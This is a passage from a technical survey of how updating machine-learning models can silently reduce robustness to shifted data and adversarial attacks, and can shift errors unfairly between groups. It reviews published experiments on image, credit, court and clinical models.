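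Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on shifted data, by 67.1% to 61.3%, even when Kumar and colleagues stopped each run at the point where it did best on that data. Training for too long therefore does not fully explain the gap. They also tried training the head first and then the whole network. This moved the features about a twentieth as far on one dataset, and across all ten it raised average shifted accuracy to 68.9% while ordinary accuracy was 85.7%. High ordinary accuracy therefore did not require the earlier loss on shifted data. These experiments show how an update chosen for its ordinary accuracy can be the worse choice on shifted data, but they compare ways of adapting one network and do not measure what users would lose when a company replaces a working product.

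### Accuracy on the line

Equally accurate models could differ greatly on unusual inputs, but they seldom do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gave good evidence of this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data (data from a different source or different conditions). With both axes suitably rescaled, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

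A line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 99.0% among 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog. It explained 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, even though Miller and colleagues scored these by a kind of fairness measure, their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Models usually did worse on shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, the length of its training or the amount of data moved it along the line and hardly ever off it. Where such a line holds, a team that picks the most accurate model on the original data also gets the most accurate one on the shifted data.

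Miller and colleagues explain the linear trend with a mathematical model in which the shift moves the data in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier depends on, so the shift disturbs all classifiers in much the same way. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead choose the direction that hurts it most. Miller and colleagues note that adversarial examples do not follow the trend, since ordinary training gives little or no protection against them while other methods of similar accuracy give some. The trend is therefore no reason to expect equally accurate models to be equally robust to attack.

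For milder disturbances, the line found by Miller and colleagues is easier to reconcile with the seed experiments than it looks. The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 2.4 points on pixelated images. Miller and colleagues also tested models with a wide range of accuracies, and a trend across that range is little help in comparing 50 copies with nearly identical accuracy. An update that raises accuracy by ten points will probably improve performance in fog as well, but unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence that performance in fog has not fallen.

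### Where the line breaks

The pattern fails under some natural shifts in the data, even without an attacker. Miller and colleagues tested breast cancer detection models on tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue caused much of the shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as another exception.

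An update that changes the model family can also move the model to a different trend line. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 75 models and found that those trained on images alone followed one trend on shifted data, while those trained on images and text together followed another. Some image-and-text models did better on shifted data than image-only models with higher ordinary accuracy. A company that replaced one of these with a more accurate image-only model could lose robustness even though the trend within each family still held.

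Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data sometimes do worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several real-world datasets and warned that researchers who select models by accuracy on unshifted data will then miss the models that do best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause, the combination of wrong labels and irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the mislabelled examples. This does little harm while those features stay much the same, but when they shift, the model's answers change too.

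A model should also recognise when an input is unlike anything it has seen, but accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the ability, averaged over many detection methods, rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls.

More recently, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the line even where it appears to hold. They trained up to 4,200 models per task and searched the shifted test data for subsets on which the models that were more accurate on ordinary data did worse. Their largest case was chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across all of the roughly 71,000 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

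Both figures can be true because gains on the remaining images can outweigh losses on the subset. If a model loses two points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains ten on the other 23%, its overall accuracy still rises by about 0.8 points. Patients with diseases of the lining of the lung were among those who fared worse under the better-scoring models.

A search designed to find bad subsets will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on models that were not used in the search. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to particular models, but this does not show that another hospital's patients would divide in the same way. The subsets also varied widely in size. In a test on sketches of common objects, the negative pattern covered only about 6% of the images.

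The choice of test sets may explain part of the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show this relationship because they leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut fail. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that identifies collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment, so the shortcut works at any hospital where most of the collapsed lungs in the test images are already being treated, but it misses patients who have not been treated yet.

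## Loss of robustness after an update

Differences between equally accurate models become a practical problem when one model replaces another. The new model may be easier to attack on average than the old one. Even if it is harder to attack on average, it may be vulnerable on particular inputs where the old model resisted attack.

### Robustness negative flips

Angioni and colleagues define a robustness negative flip as an input on which a tester finds no successful attack against the old model but does find one against the new model. Take a photograph of a cat that both models label correctly. The tester searches for a small alteration, within a fixed limit, that makes the old model answer wrongly. If the search fails, the tester starts again from the original photograph and searches for an alteration that fools the new model. If this search succeeds, the photograph is a robustness negative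 flip, even though the new model still recognises the unaltered cat. (For a text model, the alteration might be a typing error or an extra space.)

The rate is a simple fraction:

robustness negative flip rate = newly attackable inputs ÷ all test inputs

An input that the old model gets wrong even when it is unaltered never counts as a loss of robustness, because the old model was not safe on it. As with ordinary flips, the change in average robustness is the share of inputs that become safe minus the share that become attackable.

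### Why each model needs its own attack

A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random alteration of the image within the allowed limit. It computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. It repeats these steps, often 20 to 50 times. These effects depend on the model's weights, so the alteration that does the most damage to the old model may do little to the new one.

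Reusing an attack designed for the old model can greatly overstate the new model's robustness, as the earlier example with a strong and a weak feature shows. The old model ignored the weak feature, while the fine-tuned model gave it 30 times the weight of the strong one. An attack on the old model therefore only lowers the strong feature, from 1 to 0.8. On that altered input, the new model's sum is 0.8 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.8, so its answer is still right. The new model's robust accuracy would be measured as 100% with the reused attack, but it is 0% under a fresh attack that shifts both features.

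A weak attack can also make an update appear to improve robustness when it does not. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took an undefended image network and trained new final layers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 0.00% with a single new layer and 6.61% with five extra layers. They suspected that the larger network fitted its data so closely that its loss had become almost flat, which left the attack with no slope to follow. When they switched to an attack whose loss does not flatten in this way, robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

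In a comparison of two models, a missed attack on the new model hides a robustness negative flip, while a missed attack on the old model can create a false one. Suppose 40% of inputs are attackable and each attack search independently misses 5% of them. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would then give a false flip rate of 40% × 5% × 95%, or 1.9%. This self-comparison is worth running first because it shows how much of a measured rate could come from missed attacks.

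### Replacing one robust classifier with another

For the 2025 published version of their study, Angioni and colleagues used seven image classifiers that other researchers had built to resist attack. Developers usually build such classifiers through adversarial training, in which they attack the training images at each step and train the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Angioni and colleagues tested the classifiers on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. They attacked each model separately with 50 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size as it runs.

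They then treated each pair of models as a possible update. In 21 of the pairings the new model was the more robust one on average, yet between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images became newly attackable. The following examples number the models from the least robust (1) to the most robust (7):

| Replacement | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Newly attackable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 by model 2 | 55.85% | 55.95% | 6.20% |
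| Model 3 by model 5 | 58.45% | 59.35% | 6.30% |
| Model 6 by model 7 | 60.55% | 63.30% | 4.00% |
| Model 1 by model 7 | 55.85% | 63.30% | 3.25% |

Replacing model 3 with model 5 also raised ordinary accuracy, from 85.3% to 87.1%. About 144 images became safe from attack, but 126 others became attackable, about 11% of those on which model 3 had been safe. A team that looked only at averages would see improvement in both ordinary and robust accuracy and miss these losses. The update causes a regression if *Q* is 100% minus the robustness negative flip rate and τ is 2 points, but not if *Q* is robust accuracy.

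An ordinary accuracy test would have missed almost all of the newly attackable images, because the new models still labelled the unaltered versions correctly. In the CIFAR-10 updates, no more than about 0.03% of images withstood attack on the old model but were mislabelled by the new one even when unaltered. For the same reason, methods that limit ordinary negative flips, such as positive-congruent training, do not necessarily limit the number of newly attackable images.

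The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where Angioni and colleagues halved the attack limit and tested four replacement models on 5,000 images. Robust accuracy rose by 3.4 to 13.1 points, but each replacement made 2.1% to 2.9% of the images newly attackable.

These rates have a standard error of only about half a point, so they are too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Their cause is less clear, because the seven models differed in architecture and training method, and the study did not include copies of one model retrained with different random seeds. Some of the flips might therefore have occurred even if a team had only retrained the old model.

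### Average losses from further training

Average robustness can also fall, and retraining a robust model on ordinary images reliably causes this. In an early study, Shafahi and colleagues adapted an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10 using only unaltered images. When they retrained just the last layer, the model reached 72.05% accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy. When they retrained the whole network with almost no constraint on its features, accuracy rose to 89.07% but robust accuracy fell to 0.61%.

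In a related experiment, the researchers kept the task the same and retrained progressively more layers of a robust network, starting from the output. Robustness held when they retrained only the last few layers, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. The robustness evidently came from features computed in the earlier layers, which full fine-tuning can distort.

Continued adversarial training can also reduce robustness. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, ten times on CIFAR-10 with a standard form of adversarial training. They compared each network at its most robust point, usually a little past halfway through training, with its final version. On average, 10.21% of the test images lost robustness and only 3.30% gained it, so robust accuracy fell from about 44.6% to 37.7%. A second form of adversarial training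 produced a smaller loss, with 7.32% of images losing robustness and 3.72% gaining it. Lee and Chung chose the most robust point by its score on the same test images, so the comparison slightly overstates the loss, but hardly by enough to explain a fall of seven points.

The final networks still classified more than 95% of the newly attackable images correctly when the images were unaltered. Lee and Chung trace the loss to training images that a network of this size cannot learn to classify robustly. All 60 of their ResNet-18 models, even at their best, misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. As training goes on, the network memorises meaningless details of these images to fit them. To test this explanation, they shuffled the labels of the difficult images and trained again. Robust accuracy on the test set declined in the same way, which suggests that the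 network had learned nothing useful from the correct labels.

Most deployed models have never had adversarial training, so they have less robustness to lose. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 such models, using seven fine-tuning methods and attacks limited to 1/255. On Caltech256, which has 256 object classes, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of training. The decline was steeper on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as telling 200 bird species apart, than on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes the model had already learned in pretraining. A team that keeps fine-tuning for the last few points of accuracy may therefore lose much of the little robustness its model has.

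### Image-text models and shifted data

In the same study, accuracy on shifted data rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without a similar decline. Other experiments suggest that it does decline, particularly those on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify photographs by comparing them with short descriptions, so it works on many tasks without fine-tuning.

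*The Geometry of Robustness* reports what happened when its authors fine-tuned one version of CLIP on ImageNet photographs in the ordinary way. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives the following accuracies:

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.35% | 81.30% |
| Newly collected ImageNet-style photographs | 61.90% | 70.60% |
| Sketches | 48.30% | 45.10% |
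| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.60% | 65.60% |
| Photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them | 50.10% | 36.60% |

The model gained 13 points on the usual test but lost 12 and 13.5 points on two of the others. The newly collected photographs closely resemble the original ones, and a team that tested robustness only on the new photographs would have seen another improvement. Deliberate attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.00% both before and after fine-tuning, so accuracy on that measure could not fall any further.

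Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement between the CLIP results and those of Li and colleagues. Their models began fine-tuning with a new, randomly set final layer and could not yet do the task, so accuracy on shifted data had to rise at first. CLIP was already good at recognising sculptures and paintings before fine-tuning. The CLIP experiment is closer to a real update, in which users already have a working model.

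Other recent studies describe the same weakness in image-text models. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning also severely damages performance on tasks outside the new training data. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual loss as fine-tuning continues and the model fits its training data more closely. Both papers propose remedies, as does *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), so all three have a reason to stress how badly plain fine-tuning performs. But the losses on CLIP are large enough to leave little doubt that they are real.

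*The Geometry of Robustness* reports that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models gave 82.50% accuracy on ImageNet and 75.10% on renditions, both higher than with plain fine-tuning. Higher accuracy therefore did not require the robustness losses seen with plain fine-tuning.

### Editing a network

Model editing is meant to avoid such side effects by changing only one behaviour. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied edits that helped image classifiers recognise vehicles on snow. They took a photograph of a car on a road and replaced the road with a snowy texture. They then adjusted the network until one of its layers responded to the snowy picture much as it had to the original, so that the later layers would give the same answer.

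Every editing method tested reduced accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted ImageNet pictures, most of which had nothing to do with snow or vehicles. Methods that could change only a small part of the network tended to do less damage. The damage also depended on the layer edited, and for some layers a single-layer edit did more harm than fine-tuning the whole network.

Editing often also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a normal accuracy test would have caught part of the loss. Brown and colleagues also measured how much worse the edited models did on corrupted pictures of the newly taught kind than on clean ones. Almost any classifier does worse on blurred pictures, so that gap is little evidence of the effect of editing. The comparison with the unedited model is better evidence. The study is several years old and covers only image models, so it doesn't measure the effects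 of editing a language model.

### Robustness lost to fairness training

An update meant to improve a model can also weaken it in a way its developers weren't looking for. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined training that encourages equal error rates across groups. They argue that it can move the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes, into a region crowded with inputs. A small change to an input near the boundary is enough to change the model's answer.

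The paper's mathematical model has two equally large groups, and the classifier has to tell from a single number which group an input belongs to. Suppose the first group's numbers cluster around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second's around +1 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the second group. By the paper's formulas, the most accurate threshold is about 0.24, which gives error rates of 10.8% for the first group and 35.2% for the second. A threshold of −0.33 makes the rates equal, and the classifier then misclassifies 25.2% of each group.

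The new threshold is closer to the centre of the compact group, where an attacker can push more inputs across it. If an attacker can shift each number by 0.2, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attack can change to wrong rises from 4.0% to 5.0%. Robust error, which also includes ordinary mistakes, rises from 27.0% to 30.3%. The best threshold for resisting attack is in the other direction, at about 0.39. If both groups had the same spread, a threshold of zero would be the most accurate, the fairest and the most robust.

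Tran and colleagues trained several kinds of image network with a penalty for unequal error rates. On face photographs, a stronger penalty narrowed the differences between ethnic groups but left inputs closer to the decision boundary on average. The share of correct answers that an attack could change was up to 9% larger than for a network trained without the penalty. Capping the loss for badly wrong answers reduced the problem, because without a cap, a few extreme mistakes can move the boundary a long way.

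The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem covers only the narrow case where the group is also the label the model predicts. In a lending model, the group and the label differ, and the effect could be smaller or absent. Ordinary errors also rose as Tran and colleagues strengthened the penalty, so an accuracy test would have given some warning.

### Whether a newly attackable input matters

Inputs that become attackable after an update can matter even if total robustness has risen. Malware detection is a good test of this, because attackers there have a strong reason to look for such inputs. Angioni and colleagues use malware detection to motivate their work but leave experiments on it for the future. Their image results can't be used to estimate how often malware inputs become attackable, because an attacker can change any pixel slightly, while changing an arbitrary byte of a program may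 stop it from running.

Suppose a detector faces 1,000 malicious programs, and attackers can disguise 400 of them well enough to evade it. An update protects against 70 of those but lets attackers disguise 60 of the other 600, so 390 can now evade the detector. If all the programs are equally common and equally harmful, the update is an improvement, and rejecting it would leave users exposed to the 70 programs in order to protect them from the 60.

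Malicious programs are seldom equally harmful, though. If one of the 60 is a widely used piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), the update could cause more damage than it prevents. An attacker can also keep a collection of blocked programs and retry them all after each update. A criminal who has already invested in one program cares only whether that program now gets through, whatever the detector's average. Defenders, too, may have come to rely on the old protection, for instance by removing another safeguard against a program that the detector always caught.

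The update matters less to an attacker who can use any program, since hundreds would get through either way. The 60 new weaknesses are therefore easiest to ignore with this kind of attacker, but the average improvement is also least valuable, because going from 400 usable programs to 390 hardly limits them.

A sensible test would weight each newly attackable program by how common and how damaging it is, and would block the update if the weighted total were too large. The defender could also run both detectors for a time and stop any program that either one flags. A program would then get through only if its disguise worked against both, which is possible for at most 330 of the 1,000. This would cause more false alarms, because harmless programs would also have to pass both detectors.

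## Loss of fairness after an update

An update can shift errors from one group of people to another without changing how many there are. Suppose a bank tests two versions of a lending model on 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The old version gives the right answer for 90% of each group. The new one does so for 92% of group A and 72% of group B:

| Correct answers | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
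|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| New model | 828 | 72 | 900 |

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for both a group of 900 people and a group of 100. If an update raises accuracy to 92% for the larger group and lowers it to 72% for the smaller one, the gap between the groups goes from 0 to 20 points. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, because the model is right about 18 more people in the larger group and 18 fewer in the smaller one.

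Negative flips are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. They have to be counted separately for each group, because the gap between groups does not show them. Suppose the update breaks 18 answers and fixes 36 in group A, and breaks 20 and fixes 2 in group B. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants but has 20 of the 38 new errors. An update can therefore widen the gap, divide the new errors less evenly, or both.

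### Measuring who bears the new errors

Buselli (2025), in *No Metric Is an Island*, gives two measures of unfair regression, the case in which negative flips fall more heavily on one group. The first takes the people in each group for whom the old model was right, and finds the share for whom the new model is wrong:

unfair regression = |(broken in A ÷ previously right in A) − (broken in B ÷ previously right in B)|

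For the bank, the shares are 18 ÷ 810 = 2.2% and 20 ÷ 90 = 22.2%, so unfair regression is 20 percentage points. Buselli calls this the demographic-parity form, after the rule that every group should receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

The second form follows equal opportunity, the rule that people who deserve a favourable decision should get it at the same rate in every group. It uses the same formula but counts only applicants who would repay. Suppose half the old model's correct answers in each group were for such applicants, and the new model refuses 9 of the 405 in group A and 18 of the 45 in group B. The shares are 2.2% and 40%, so unfair regression is about 38 percentage points. The first form also counts loans wrongly granted, which dilutes the measured harm to people wrongly refused.

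Both forms divide by the number of answers the old model got right in a group, whereas Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all inputs. Suppose the old model was right for 90 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in another, and the update makes nine of those correct answers wrong in each group. The negative flip rate is 9% in both groups. Buselli's method gives 10% and 18%, which better describe the risk of losing a correct answer.

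Unfair regression and the fairness gap can move in opposite directions. With two groups of 100 people, for example, one update might leave group A's answers unchanged while breaking 15 of group B's answers and fixing 35. Another might break four answers in each group but fix 14 in group A and only four in group B.

| | Correct in A | Correct in B | Fairness gap | Unfair regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
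| First update | 80 → 80 | 60 → 80 | 20 → 0 points | 25 points |
| Second update | 80 → 90 | 80 → 80 | 0 → 10 points | 0 points |

The first update is good for group B as a whole, and a bank that deals mostly with new applicants should probably accept it. But if the same people come back every year to renew a loan, the 15 people the bank now misjudges have a stronger complaint.

### Experiments on credit, medical and court data

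Buselli tested for unfair regression on four public datasets. They concern credit risk in Germany, irregular heartbeats, reoffending by US defendants (the COMPAS data) and whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Each experiment trained a model on a small sample, retrained it on five to fourteen times as much data, and compared the two versions on a quarter of the dataset held back for testing. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions, with accuracy from the runs that used the demographic-parity form:

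| Data | Groups | Accuracy | Unfair regression, parity form | Unfair regression, opportunity form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | foreign or not | 69% → 74% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Heartbeat | men, women | 67% → 74% | 14 points | 10 points |
| COMPAS | white, other | 57% → 74% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Adult income | men, women | 76% → 81% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The two forms differ most on the German data. The opportunity form rose to 53 points there, the highest figure in the experiments, when the update also replaced the model with a more flexible type. The heartbeat data showed the reverse pattern when the old and new models were both of the flexible type, with 33 points on the parity form and 10 on the opportunity form.

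The German figures are the least reliable. One group has only 37 of the 1,000 people, so about nine of them would be in the test set, and the old model would classify about six of those correctly. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, random variation always pushes the result above zero. If an update made 15% of the previously correct answers wrong in each group, the measured difference would still average about 11 points with only six people in the smaller group. The opportunity form uses even fewer people from this group.

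The COMPAS result is firmer, since its test set has about 1,500 people. But the old COMPAS model, trained on 231 cases, was right only 57% of the time. A company replacing a model that already works well would probably change fewer answers. The tiny figures for Adult income may also have a dull explanation. The old model there was hardly better than one that gives everyone the same answer, and an update of such a model breaks few correct answers unless it starts to answer very differently. The experiments show that unfair regression happens, but they are a poor guide to its usual size. (Buselli also reduced it by changing how the new model was tuned and trained.)

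### From support vector machines to neural networks

All of these models were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of examples. Buselli's formulas use only the two versions' answers, so they apply unchanged to neural networks, but the numerical results may not carry over. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so retraining on the same data with the same settings gives essentially the same model. In a neural network, randomness in training causes additional flips, as the two copies of ResNet-18 showed.

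Those extra flips can affect some groups more than others. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict from US census data who earns more than $50,000. The difference in error rates between men and women, averaged over two kinds of error, varied widely between runs, while the overall score hardly changed. High-earning women were the rarest group in the data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely to change during later training as those of any other group.

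Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. Fairness gaps rose and fell almost together in runs with the same order but different starting weights, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in runs with the same starting weights but different orders. The most recent examples had the largest effect. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 finished networks for one more pass over the same data, changing only the mix of high and low earners of one sex in the final batches. This raised accuracy for one group and lowered it for another, with little effect on overall accuracy except at extreme mixes. An update can therefore make a network less fair even when it adds no new data.

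However, the smaller group does not always have the most changed predictions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* compared models of nearly equal accuracy and found that predictions changed more often for people whose outcomes were hard to predict. These were more often women in German credit data and people over 60 in a health dataset, but in the Adult income data they were more often men, the larger and better-off group. A team therefore can't infer from group sizes alone who will be affected by the new errors.

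Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation in fairness between training runs. Graphics processors do many calculations in parallel, and tiny rounding differences between runs can lead to different models. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained 27 kinds of model 16 times each with the same seed, data and settings. The variation was largest for a classifier of celebrity photographs, where the gap in favourable answers between men and women ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. For another model, two runs scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of unequal treatment, so only the first would have met the 20% limit used in a US legal case.

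The 12.6-point range is the largest of many that Qian and colleagues measured. For a network that labels objects in everyday scenes, the same gap varied by less than 0.1 points. But that figure averages over many labels, and on another measure the result for a single label ranged from perfectly fair to completely unfair. A team can't attribute a wider gap to new data until it knows how much the gap varies between training runs, which was also true of the speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained.

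### Fairness drift in clinical models

Hospitals often use a model for years while patients and treatments change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines fairness drift as a change in performance over time that differs between groups. Updates usually aim to restore performance for the whole population, so they might not correct fairness drift.

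In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then left one copy of each model alone, updated another whenever its calibration worsened, and compared the two every quarter until 2023. Both copies were tested on the same patients, which separates the effect of updating from that of drift.

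The models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and this gap grew in models that were not updated. Updating brought the gap almost back to its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the model for deaths and made no detectable difference in the pneumonia model. Without updates, the pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the resulting gap.

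For pneumonia, however, the untouched model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updating improved the men's predictions more than the women's, which left a wider gap than leaving the model alone. One likely reason is that the updates targeted the whole population, in which men's operations outnumbered women's ten to one. Judged by the gap alone, updating made fairness worse, but it harmed neither group's calibration. Rejecting the update to keep the gap small would therefore be levelling down.

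The loss was clearer in the readmission model. Updating it restored its accuracy, but the share of actual readmissions it caught fell below the original 69%, which a hospital checking only accuracy would have missed.

Davis and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their updates adjusted the predicted risks but didn't train new trees. Fine-tuning a neural network changes far more of the model, so its effects on groups could be larger. The study was also exploratory and tested many trends, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

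### Robust training and unequal protection

Training a network to resist attack can help some kinds of input much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared an ordinary image network with an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each class. They report these error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

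| Class | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. Average error on unaltered pictures also rose, from about 7% to 15.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected this change. The wider disparity might therefore be just a by-product of a generally worse model.

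Xu and colleagues answer this with a mathematical model in which average accuracy barely falls. The model has the same form as the earlier example from Tran and colleagues, in which the most accurate threshold misclassifies 10.8% of the compact group and 35.2% of the other. The threshold that best resists attack misclassifies 8.2% and 38.1%. Average error rises only from 23.0% to 23.1%, but the gap between the groups widens from 24 to 30 percentage points. An attack pushes both groups towards the middle, and the threshold that best resists it misclassifies more of the group that was already hard to classify.

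*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that unequal class sizes can have the same effect even when the classes are equally spread out. In one example, the larger class has about 7.4 times as many members as the smaller one. The most accurate classifier makes almost no mistakes in either class. The most robust one still makes almost none in the larger class but misclassifies half of the smaller one. Overall accuracy falls by only about six points, because the smaller class is less than an eighth of the data. When the classes are the same size, robustness lowers accuracy in both without favouring either. The paper also found that class size has a different effect when the data contain many extreme values, so the result does not always hold.

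Later experiments support the observation more than any single explanation of it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports unequal accuracy between classes across many datasets and network designs, and finds that adversarial training seems to make it worse. Giving weak classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that cats were the least protected class in 76% of them, which suggests that something about the cat images makes them hard to protect. The more robust models also tended to have larger differences between classes. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the paper measured disparity as the best class's score minus the worst's, which grows if every score rises in proportion. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*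 (2025) lists several proposed remedies that adjust the training loss or the strength of the attack for each class.

The evidence on groups of people is less alarming than the evidence on classes such as cats and cars. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained a small neural network on the Adult income data with and without adversarial training. The network predicted a high income for men more often than for women, and adversarial training barely changed this gap, which was 18.6 points after ordinary training and 18.3 after adversarial training. Under attack, the gap grew by 5.6 points in the ordinary network but by only 0.6 in the adversarially trained one.

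A classifier can also be easier to attack on one group than on another, even when it is perfectly accurate on both. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They compare two classifiers that label every point correctly. Small alterations to the inputs can fool the first on 70% of one group and 30% of the other, but the second on only 30% of each. Replacing the second classifier with the first would not change accuracy or any fairness measure based on unaltered inputs, but it would make one group much easier to attack. Nanda and colleagues also tested neural networks on photographs of faces and objects, and found less robust subgroups in almost every case.

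### Choosing a fairness measure before the update

Fairness measures can contradict each other so directly that the same update is an improvement by one and a regression by another. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40. Two lending models, each right for 90% of both groups, treat them as follows:

| | Old model, A | Old model, B | New model, A | New model, B |
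|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 36 | 50 | 40 |
| Approved, would default | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 90% | 90% | 83% | 100% |

The update closes a 16-point gap in approval rates between groups, which improves demographic parity, but it creates a 17-point gap in approval rates among people who would repay, which worsens equal opportunity. Overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups do not change. Both sets of figures are correct, so further testing cannot settle whether the update made the model less fair.

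Rivas and Frank prove that equal approval rates are compatible with an equal-opportunity gap of any size. In the extreme case, half of each group would repay a loan and a bank approves half of each group, but it approves everyone who would repay in one group and everyone who would default in the other. Their experiments showed a milder version when they retrained the robust network with a limit on the parity gap, which cut that gap from 18.3 to 10.0 points. The network had recognised high-earning men 8.7 points more often than high-earning women, and after retraining it recognised the women 8.7 points more often. These averages come from only three training runs and vary by about five points, so the exact match means little, but the gap also changed sign in a simpler model.

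The hospital models raise the same problem, but it is easier to overlook. In 2013, the pneumonia model was nine percentage points more accurate for women than for men, yet the share of actual cases it caught was about 18 points lower for women. Women got pneumonia less often, and most of a model's correct predictions are for patients who stay well. A hospital that compared only accuracy would conclude that the model favoured women, even though it missed more of their cases proportionally.

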